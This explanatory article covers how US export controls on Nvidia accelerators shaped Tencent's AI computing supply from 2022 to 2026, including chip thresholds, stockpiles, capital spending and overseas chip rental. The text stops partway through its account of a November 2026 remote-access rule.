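# Tencent Cloud, AI computing power and US chip export controls

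## Which chips US rules let Tencent buy

Tencent, a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen, runs the messaging app WeChat and is the world's largest video game company. Its cloud business, Tencent Cloud, rents out storage, software and processor time in Tencent's data centres, so customers don't have to buy their own machines. A growing share of that processor time goes to artificial intelligence, which runs on accelerators (also called GPUs), chips that do large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The American company Nvidia makes the most widely used ones. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which accelerators Nvidia may sell to Chinese buyers, and it has changed the restrictions several times.

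Tencent's accelerators have to serve the engineers who build its Hunyuan family of AI models, its apps and Tencent Cloud's outside customers. The apps need more of the chips than one might expect. In *AI Strengthened Existing Core Businesses* (2026), a press release on Tencent's 2025 results, chairman Ma Huateng credited AI with better ad targeting and more engagement with the company's games. Tencent reports cloud revenue as part of its fintech and business services segment, which brought in RMB 229.43 billion of the company's RMB 751.77 billion in 2025, according to Sun (2026), in *Tencent Cloud Achieves Scaled Profitability for First Time in 2025*. The company's results announcement attributed the cloud unit's new profitability partly to business demand for AI work. But Tencent acknowledged that chip restrictions had held back its spending in 2025, Reuters (2026) reported.

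Before 2022, Tencent bought chips from Nvidia like any other large customer. Tencent Cloud began renting out Nvidia's data-centre chips in the 2010s, and the two companies announced a cloud gaming partnership in 2019. In 2020, Nvidia named Tencent Cloud among the firms planning to offer its new A100 chip. Most of Tencent's data centres are in mainland China, but its cloud business also has sites abroad, including in Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia.

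### The October 2022 rule and the slower link

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. On 7 October 2022 it imposed a licence requirement on advanced AI chips bound for China. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, so most could be expected to fail. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the requirement on military grounds, such as weapons design and faster battlefield decisions, and also cited surveillance. But the requirement applies to every buyer in China, so an exporter needs the same licence to sell these chips to a games company in Shenzhen as to a weapons laboratory.

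A chip fell under the rule only if it crossed two thresholds at once. One was interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip passes data to other chips: 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding both directions together and leaving out the chip's link to its own working memory. The other was a performance score of 4,800 or more. BIS later named this score total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

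In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chips can usually handle numbers half as long at twice the speed, so the product of speed and bit length stays the same, and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different number format. If the products differ, the highest one counts. The speed is the theoretical maximum for "dense" arithmetic, which doesn't skip zeros. Many of the headline figures in Nvidia's brochures are twice as high because they assume that the chip skips zeros.

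According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second. Both thresholds are just low enough to cover it, presumably by design. Its successor, the H100, far exceeds both.

Since a chip had to cross both lines, Nvidia needed to bring only one number down, and it chose the interconnect. The A800 is an A100 with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 is an H100 with the link cut from 900 to 400. Nvidia left the main AI arithmetic alone. An H800 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

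989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

That is more than three times the performance threshold, but the chip was still legal to sell to Tencent without a licence. When many chips train one model together, they have to keep exchanging partial results, and the slower link makes them wait longer for each other. Engineers can avoid some of this waiting by running calculations during the transfers. The slower link makes no difference to work that fits on a single chip.

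### The October 2023 rule and performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quoted the agency's reason, which was that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule dropped the interconnect test, so a high total processing performance (TPP) alone was now enough to restrict a chip. The A800 and H800 therefore needed licences too, and BIS would review applications for both with a presumption of denial.

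BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie says this is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. If Nvidia had cut an H100 into quarters, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the 4,800 line, and the four together would match the original's computing power. But each quarter would have the same performance density as the whole chip, which is roughly 19 given the H100's area of about 814 square millimetres.

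The two measures combine into two tiers:

- A data-centre chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For China, BIS presumes denial.
- The lower tier takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also takes in chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For chips just below the main limit, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes it, BIS created a licence exception that required the exporter to notify the agency.

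Nvidia's answer was the H20, which uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with most of its arithmetic power disabled. It does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

The result, 2,370, is just under the 2,400 line. Because it is above 1,600, the density test still applies. The chip's large area keeps its density down to about 2.9 (2,370 divided by 814), under the limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore fell below both thresholds for the lower tier, and Nvidia could sell it to Tencent without a licence until April 2025, when the US government required one by separate order.

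The 2023 package also affected Tencent's foreign data centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that BIS extended the licence requirement worldwide for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Tencent could therefore no longer avoid the requirement by having an H100 delivered to Frankfurt, though the requirement did not cover renting one from a foreign owner.

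### Seven chips compared

The table rounds Nvidia's figures for the server versions of each chip. "Free" means BIS's chip thresholds required no licence for a sale to an ordinary commercial buyer in China, and "denied" means BIS's default was to refuse a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | From October 2022 | From November 2023 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
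| A100 | 4,990 | 2.0 | 600 | Denied | Denied | Within case-by-case limits |
| A800 | 4,990 | 2.0 | 400 | Free | Denied | Within case-by-case limits |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 | Denied | Denied | Within case-by-case limits |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 400 | Free (on sale from 2023) | Denied | Within case-by-case limits |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | 900 | Not yet made | Free until April 2025, then licence needed | Licence needed |
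| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 | Not yet made | Denied | Case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Not yet made | Denied | Denied |

The last column reflects a change that BIS made in January 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the agency now reviews applications individually for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, while the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds them. The older chips are also below both limits, but an exporter has to meet a long list of other conditions before BIS can grant any licence.

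The important drop in the computing power of the chips Tencent could lawfully buy came in November 2023. For some months before that, it could buy Nvidia's H800, which was released earlier that year and matches the H100 in AI arithmetic. The best chip it could lawfully buy afterwards had 15% of that arithmetic power.

### Why the H20 is weak for training and good for inference

That 15% is a poor guide to the H20's value to a company like Tencent, because the two main jobs in AI, training and inference, strain different parts of a chip. Training builds a model by using a huge body of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model for users.

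In training, a chip pushes thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model together. It uses each parameter it fetches from memory thousands of times, so training speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. At their theoretical peak, a thousand H800s would need about five days and a thousand H20s about 33. Real training runs fall well short of the peak on either chip, but the ratio of nearly seven to one would roughly hold. A buyer could in principle make up the difference with seven times as many H20s, and the H20 kept the full 900-gigabyte interconnect, which helps when a job is spread across that many chips. The buyer would have to pay for the extra chips and for the electricity and buildings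 to run them.

Inference works differently because a model writes its answer one token at a time. If the same 70-billion-parameter model is stored at one byte per parameter, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes from memory for every token. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so this takes about 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes around half a millisecond. The H800 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and needs about 21 milliseconds to read the same data. For a single user, the H20 is therefore faster than the H800, despite its reduced computing power.

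The H20's advantage narrows when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone's calculations. On the numbers above, the H20 would fall behind the H800 at around 45 simultaneous users. In practice it takes more users than that, because the chip must also read stored data for each user's conversation, which again depends on memory speed. Long prompts favor the H800, because the model processes the whole prompt together, as it does text in training, and the H20 is slow at this.

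BIS's 2022 and 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 had. The 2023 rule was well suited to slowing the training of large Chinese models. It did much less to stop Tencent from running models for the users of its apps, which takes a great deal of computing at a company like Tencent.

### The Pentagon list is a separate matter

In January 2025 the US Department of Defense added Tencent to its list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that requires it. The list has a different legal basis and different effects from the chip rules, though news coverage often confuses them. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* explains that the 1260H list neither freezes assets nor blocks exports, and that it is distinct from the Commerce Department's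 Entity List, which restricts what a named company may receive. Nvidia would still need the same licence to sell Tencent an H200 if the Pentagon removed Tencent from the 1260H list.

The listing does limit dealings with the Pentagon itself. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the Pentagon has been barred since 30 June 2026 from signing, renewing or extending procurement contracts with listed companies or firms they control, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include theirs, with an exception for components. The Pentagon also may not contract with companies that use lobbyists who also work for listed firms.

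Other American businesses can still deal with Tencent, though the listing can make them wary. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Defense issues updated section 1260H Chinese military companies list* warns that a listing can be a red flag for "military end user" status under the export rules. This is the only way the list could affect Tencent's chip supply, because anyone applying for an H200 licence must confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military users. A listing doesn't establish that Tencent is such a user, but it gives a cautious exporter reason to check further.

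Tencent's shares fell 7.3% on the news, ABC News reported. In a stock exchange filing the same day, *Voluntary Announcement* (2025), the company called the listing a mistake, said the list concerned only US defence procurement and did not affect its business, and promised to ask for reconsideration and go to court if necessary.

The listing still appears to stand. The Pentagon published a new list in February 2026, withdrew it at once without explanation, and issued another in June that included Tencent. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives its reason in a single line, which says that Tencent is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA", the Chinese military. In the entries for Alibaba and Baidu, the Pentagon also accuses those companies of contributing to China's defence industry.

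The Pentagon has since removed one company, the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec, from its list. The removal came in November 2026 after a judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the judge left room for a new designation if the department explained its evidence accurately, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026). Alibaba and the memory-chip maker CXMT had sued the Pentagon by the end of August, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). There has been no report of Tencent filing a similar suit or being removed from the list.

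## What Tencent bought and stockpiled

A company that expects a ban on a chip can stockpile it by buying more than it needs right away. Training doesn't use chips up, so a stockpile lasts until models need more computing power than it provides, the chips break or cost too much to run compared with newer ones, or the company needs them for other work.

It is hard to predict how long a stockpile of chips will stay useful, even for someone who knows exactly how many chips are in it. If a company's chips can train this year's model in 30 days and each generation needs four times the computing of the last, the next model would take 120 days and the one after that 480. By then, a competitor with new chips would probably have moved on to a newer model. If the company's engineers also found ways to halve the computing at each generation, the same two models would take 60 and 120 days.

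### What Tencent discloses

Outsiders don't know how many chips Tencent has stockpiled, because the company publishes its capital expenditure every quarter but not its chip counts. Its results announcement for the third quarter of 2026, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), defines capital expenditure as spending mainly on IT infrastructure (computers, parts and software), data centres, land use rights, office campuses and intellectual property other than media content, and gives a single total for all of these. Hong Kong's listing rules also require Tencent's annual report to describe the main risks to its business. These plainly include export controls, but a description of the risk wouldn't show how many chips Tencent has.

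Executives say more on earnings calls, where analysts ask about chips directly. But the numbers have to come from analysts' estimates and unnamed people quoted in the press, and the press figures often combine several companies.

### The A800 and H800 orders of 2023

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips between them. According to DCD (2023), a trade publication summarising the story, $1 billion was for delivery that year and included about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion was for 2024. The companies feared that Washington would soon ban the A800 too. Nvidia replied that internet companies spend billions a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead, according to Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*. Both accounts may be true, since early orders are consistent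 with either motive.

Tencent's share of the $5 billion is unknown. An even split among the four companies would give it 25,000 of the A800s, but there is no reason to assume they split the order evenly. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) relayed a Chinese report that ByteDance alone had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips that year, or around 100,000 units. If those were the same orders, they would leave nothing for the other three companies. The $4 billion for 2024 is even less certain. On 23 October 2023 the US government made the licence requirement for the A800 and H800 effective immediately, ahead of the rest of the new rule, according to an Nvidia securities filing. Without a licence, Nvidia could no longer deliver any A800s or H800s in the order.

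Tencent was the first company to order the H800, according to Deng in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. In April 2023 it announced a high-performance computing cluster (HCC) built on the chip. A cluster is a group of servers wired together to work on one job. Pandaily's *Tencent Cloud Launches New High-Performance Computing Cluster* describes Tencent-designed servers with a "3.2T" connection between them. This presumably means 3.2 terabits per second, though some coverage said terabytes, which would be eight times as much.

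Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC* reported that the cluster performed three times as well as the previous generation in Tencent's own tests, while Yicai Global's *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push* said four times. Tencent had already cut the training time for its first trillion-parameter model, finished in October 2022, from 50 days to 11 on the same data, and it said the new cluster would reduce this to 4.

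The drop from 50 days to 11 came before the new cluster, so the H800 did not contribute to it. The 4-day figure was a projection. Cutting 11 days to 4 would make training 2.75 times as fast, which is closer to "three times" than "four". The chips alone would be expected to give about that gain, since an H800 does 16-bit arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as an A100 or A800 (989 against 312 trillion operations per second). A Tencent Cloud article for developers lists the H800's speed as up to 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is probably the doubled brochure figure.

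### "A couple more generations"

In November 2023, as the tighter US rule was taking effect, Tencent's president Martin Lau told analysts that the company had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China. Deng reported that Lau said it was enough to keep developing Hunyuan for "at least a couple more generations", though Tencent would also look for domestic alternatives. "Generations" is an imprecise measure because Lau gave no model size or timetable, and a couple of generations would need far fewer chips if the models grew modestly than if they grew fast.

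The promise also covered only Hunyuan. On the same call, Lau said the ban would affect Tencent's ability to offer AI chips to outside customers through its cloud business.

Tencent went on to buy a new chip, the H20, so nobody can now test how long its 2023 stock would have lasted.

### The H20 orders of 2024 and early 2025

The research firm Omdia estimated that Tencent bought about 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024 (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*). The Hopper generation includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20. Omdia put ByteDance at about the same number, Microsoft at 485,000 and Meta at 224,000, with Amazon and Google below 200,000 each. DCD (2024), covering the same estimate, wrote that Tencent had ordered the chips, which does not mean it had received them. Nvidia declined to comment.

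On this count Tencent was ahead of Meta, but the count treats all Hopper chips as equal. The H20 was the only one that Nvidia could sell to Tencent that year without a licence. If all 230,000 were H20s, their peak arithmetic in terms of H800s comes to:

230,000 × 148 ÷ 989 ≈ 34,000

Tencent bought slightly more chips than Meta, but their combined arithmetic capacity was about 15% of Meta's if Meta's chips were H100s or H200s, which match the H800 in arithmetic speed.

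What the calculation leaves out above all is memory speed, the H20's strength in inference. The same sum with the two chips' memory bandwidths, in terabytes per second, gives:

230,000 × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 275,000

The same purchase is equivalent to 34,000 H800s for some jobs and 275,000 for others, with most real work somewhere in between. These figures don't account for the H20's faster link to other chips, the extra electricity and floor space that so many chips need, or the chips Tencent already owned. Some of those were abroad. Zhang and Zheng (2025) reported in *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* that Tencent's overseas cloud and gaming operations used A100s and H100s.

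Chinese companies' orders for Nvidia's H20 chips in early 2025 were the clearest case of buying ahead of a ban. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, two people with direct knowledge of the deals told The Information. Nvidia's sales in China had totaled $17 billion over the previous twelve months, so the companies ordered nearly a year's worth in one quarter. The Information didn't report how much of this was Tencent's.

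It was also unclear how much Nvidia could deliver before Washington acted. In April 2025, the US began requiring a licence to export the H20. Nvidia later reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for its quarter ending that month. Some of the chips may have shipped shortly before that quarter, but most of the $16 billion can't have arrived before the requirement took effect.

### Enough for Tencent, too few for its customers

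In November 2025, two years after Lau's remark about generations, Tencent's position sounded much the same. On its third-quarter earnings call, Tencent (2025) said it had enough GPUs for internal use, but supply was limiting revenue from outside cloud customers. In *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*, Mo and Goh (2025) quote Lau telling analysts that Tencent serves its own needs first when chips are short, and that without the shortage "our cloud revenue should be growing more".

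The two statements are consistent, but the second makes the first less impressive. Tencent can take chips from its rental business, so it will have enough for its own use until that business runs out. Having "sufficient" chips is therefore weak evidence of a large stockpile. Tencent's decisions to turn down revenue and cut its spending plans for the year are better evidence of scarcity. Asked whether the cut reflected a new AI strategy or lower expected demand, Tencent said it was neither, and that the availability of chips had changed.

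Tencent's cloud revenue rose 35% in the third quarter of 2026, which the company credited partly to assigning more computing power to GPU rental and to selling access to models. Chief strategy officer James Mitchell said he had not yet seen chip restrictions hurt the cloud business and that Tencent was adding capacity through Chinese suppliers, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (Zheng, 2026). Lau now expected the shortage to affect training instead, which Tencent had described as safe in 2023 and 2025, and said on the same call that the company's next model might take longer to appear.

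### Capital expenditure

Tencent's spending record is the only continuous data series that bears on its chip purchases. Some of the figures below come from Tencent, either directly or through press reports, and others are calculated from them. For example, Tencent said its capital expenditure grew 221% in 2024, and KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter* (2025) puts the 2024 total at 76.8 billion yuan, so the 2023 total must have been about 23.9 billion yuan.

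| Period | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 23.9 | Worked out from 2024 growth |
| 2024 | 76.8 | Reported |
| 2025 | about 79 | Reported |
| First quarter 2025 | about 27.5 | Nine-month total less the next two quarters |
| Second quarter 2025 | 19.1 | Reported |
| Third quarter 2025 | 13.0 | Reported |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 19 to 20 | Full year less nine months |
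| First quarter 2026 | 31.9 | Reported |
| Second quarter 2026 | 52.8 | Reported |
| Third quarter 2026 | 81.4 | Reported |

Tencent's capital spending followed the chip rules fairly closely through the end of 2025. It tripled in 2024, when the H20 could be sold freely. In 2025 it peaked in the first quarter, during the rush of H20 orders, then fell for two quarters. According to KrASIA, Tencent had told investors to expect capital expenditure in the "low teens" as a percentage of 2025 revenue, which analysts took to mean roughly 90 billion yuan. It spent 79 billion. Lau told reporters in March 2026 that this was below the company's plans because it couldn't get enough advanced chips (Mo and Kim, 2026, *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026*).

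Chips accounted for only part of the drop in Tencent's capital expenditure, which was 24%, or about 4 billion yuan, lower in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Based on the breakdown Tencent gave on its earnings call, about a third of the drop came from what it calls non-operating spending, which had been high the year before because of construction.

In 2026, Tencent's spending was no longer linked to Nvidia. The company spent 166.2 billion yuan in nine months, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined, while US rules still kept Nvidia's best chips out of mainland China. Lau also said equipment prices were unusually high, so each yuan bought less than before.

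Even in calmer years, chips were only part of Tencent's capital expenditure, which was $10.7 billion in 2024. At $12,000 each, near the bottom of the range in press reports that year, 230,000 H20s would have cost about $2.8 billion.

The figures in the table also don't show when Tencent paid, because they are on an accrual basis and record a cost when Tencent incurs it. Server suppliers usually give it 60 days to pay. In the third quarter of 2025 it recorded 13.0 billion yuan but paid out about 20 billion, much of it presumably for servers from the quarter before. With prepayments, by contrast, Tencent pays before any equipment arrives.

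Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, was negative in the third quarter of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*. Without prepayments for computing power, it would have been 16.9 billion yuan, according to DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026). Tencent must therefore have prepaid more than 16.9 billion yuan for computing power that quarter.

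Wei (2026) reports in *腾讯：现金资本支出已经处于峰值水平，预计会开始回落* that management asked analysts to use the cash figure of 65 billion yuan for that quarter instead of the 81 billion, to avoid counting some items twice. Management added that the cash figure could swing back in some quarters because Tencent had cancelled some prepaid contracts. Neither figure shows when any chips arrived.

Depreciation is a rough check on how much equipment arrived, since a company starts depreciating a server only when it is ready for use. Tencent's depreciation of property and equipment rose from 9.6 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 to 12.0 billion in the third. If the new equipment has a life of five years, or 20 quarters, the increase corresponds to about 49 billion yuan of additional equipment in service. Tencent therefore seems to have received a great deal of hardware in 2026, but its accounts don't show who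 made it.

### Two forecasts for 2027

On the November 2026 earnings call, Mitchell said that Tencent's cash spending had reached its peak and would probably fluctuate around that level through 2027 before declining, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). But two weeks later Reuters cited an unnamed source who expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. The Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), said that Chinese internet companies were revising their budgets after Washington tightened the rules on renting Nvidia chips abroad.

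Mitchell's forecast and the source's account are hard to reconcile. Four quarters at 65 billion yuan would come to 260 billion, probably more than the total for 2026, which began with a much lower quarter. The source may have meant a different measure of spending or had newer information. Mitchell's forecast is at least backed by signed long-term contracts, while the source is one person describing plans that the companies had not settled.

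The loss of Nvidia chips would not by itself explain a large fall in spending. One source told Reuters that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on them in 2027, which is less than half of what it paid out in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and most of it if it lost access altogether. But those suppliers can't meet demand, AsiaOne reported, so some of the money may go unspent.

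## How two governments and overseas rental shaped Tencent's supply

Tencent's supply depends on access, meaning the use of a chip's computing power, whether or not Tencent owns the chip. It can buy chips and import them into mainland China, buy chips and keep them in data centres elsewhere (including chips it is not allowed to import), or rent time on chips that another company owns abroad. The US and Chinese governments have different powers over each route.

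| Route | What Washington can do | What Beijing can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and import | Refuse the exporter a licence | Stop chips at customs or tell companies not to order them |
| Buy and keep abroad | Refuse the exporter a licence (since November 2023) | Put pressure on Tencent as a Chinese company |
| Rent abroad | Very little until November 2026; now refuse a licence for the data centre's chips | Put pressure on Tencent, or limit the data it sends abroad |

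### The H20: a licence from Washington, objections from Beijing

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip still fell below the published thresholds, which had not changed. As a result, Tencent lost its main source of new Nvidia chips. Nvidia later reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplier orders it could no longer use.

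In July, Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant the licences. In August, the company agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Critics pointed out that a payment does not make a dangerous chip safer, and that the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia told investors that the government had still not put the arrangement into a regulation by late August.

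Meanwhile, Beijing had begun to object. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors" that would let someone track a chip or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that it did. Members of the US Congress had proposed mandatory location tracking for exported chips, which gave the suspicion some basis. In August, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had called in Tencent and other internet companies and asked why they were buying H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. The officials did not ban the purchases.

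They went further in September, when the regulator told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to the Financial Times. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for China to stay within the US limits.

Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. Washington was by then willing to license the chip, so US policy alone can't explain the drop. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Some buyers may also have had enough H20s after the rush of orders early in the year, or preferred to wait for a better chip. But Beijing's pressure probably caused much of the drop, in the same months that Tencent was telling analysts it could not get enough chips. Beijing seems to have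 accepted that shortage to give Chinese chipmakers more customers.

### The H200 and Hong Kong

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put chips up to the H200's level under case-by-case review. The US government collects its share as an import tariff, because the chips have to pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan.

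The conditions matter as much as the thresholds. The Federal Register text caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. Tencent shares that allowance with every other Chinese buyer, and the allowance will grow slowly if American customers are buying newer chips instead. The exporter must also show that the sales won't divert factory capacity from chips for other customers. Buyers must screen their own users to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, which is a heavier burden for a cloud company than for one that only uses its chips internally.

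According to press reports in August 2026, Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s out of up to 100,000 that Washington had cleared, and Beijing was steering the chips to Hong Kong. In peak arithmetic, the delivery was worth:

10,000 × 989 ÷ 148 ≈ 67,000 H20s

That is nearly 30% of the 230,000 chips Omdia estimates Tencent bought in 2024, if those were all H20s. The full 100,000 would be worth almost three times the 2024 purchase.

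The chips need the same American licence whether they go to Hong Kong or the mainland, because US export controls treat the city as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). But Hong Kong has its own customs service, so Tencent could receive the chips there without Beijing opening the mainland to them. Beijing probably wanted to let Tencent have some powerful Nvidia chips while keeping the mainland's data centres as a market for Chinese ones.

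### Why Tencent could rent what it could not buy

The 2023 rule stopped Tencent from avoiding the licence requirement by taking delivery abroad. The Biden administration later moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. This left exporters unsure whether the requirement still applied, and Holland & Knight (2026) note that BIS received questions about it. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the requirement remained fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

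Renting was lawful because of how BIS defined an export. In January 2009 the agency concluded that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a Japanese company buys a Blackwell chip, installs it in Osaka and rents it to Tencent, the chip stays with the Japanese company while Tencent sends it data and instructions and receives the results.

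BIS took that position years before anyone trained a large language model, when renting computing power was no substitute for buying the world's best AI chips. In May 2025 it warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but Chinese customers could still rent computing power for ordinary commercial work.

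### 15,000 Blackwells in Osaka and Sydney

The best-documented use of this route involves Datasection, a data business listed in Tokyo that moved into AI data centres. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured access to much of Datasection's stock of about 15,000 Blackwell chips, at sites in Osaka and Sydney. Datasection had signed the contracts, worth more than $1.2 billion, through an intermediary, so Tencent was not its direct customer. Tencent said its use of cloud services was legal.

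Tencent had a good case that the arrangement complied with the rules at the time. A direct contract would not have needed a licence either, so the intermediary was not a way around a ban on renting, though it did make Tencent's role harder for outsiders to see.

A B200 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, the peak arithmetic of the 15,000 chips is equivalent to:

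15,000 × 2,250 ÷ 148 ≈ 228,000 H20s

The Datasection contracts therefore covered about as much arithmetic as all the Hopper chips Omdia attributed to Tencent for 2024, again assuming those were H20s. In memory bandwidth the picture is very different:

15,000 × 8.0 ÷ 4.0 = 30,000 H20s

The rented chips were therefore most useful to Tencent for training, where the H20 is weak. They were less useful for inference, which Tencent could run on H20s in China. Tencent would have reasons to keep inference there anyway, since answers reach users sooner from a nearby data centre and Chinese law restricts sending users' personal data abroad.

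### The Oracle lease

Tencent then rented on a larger scale. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) describes a five-year lease of about 100,000 chips in several Oracle data centres in South-East Asia, citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. It was Tencent's largest overseas lease with an American cloud provider. Tencent executives said the company would use new computing power first to train bigger Hunyuan models, then to run them, and that Tencent Cloud might later rent it out.

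Downing (2026) points out in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* that neither Tencent nor Oracle has said which chips are involved. Their combined peak arithmetic performance would equal that of about 670,000 H20s if they are H100s, or about 1.5 million if they are B200s. The price comes to roughly $1.60 per chip per hour if the chips run around the clock, which Downing puts at 43% below standard H100 rates. The low price could mean the chips are older, but a customer that commits to five years and pays early would expect a discount anyway.

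Tencent was paying about 30% upfront, or $2.1 billion. Its cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, by 13.8 billion yuan, which chief financial officer John Lo attributed to heavy AI spending and prepayments for computing power.

Other Chinese companies also rented computing power overseas. Dina notes that ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British cloud company. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the market for rented AI computing in South-East Asia.

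### The November 2026 rule

In mid-November 2026, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, the US government issued a rule to close the rental route. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

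The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still focuses on the hardware. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies "a significant volume of computing power", directly or indirectly, so using an intermediary no longer avoids the requirement. Applications get case-by-case review, so the rule is not an outright ban.

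Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the chips' individual scores. In chips, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

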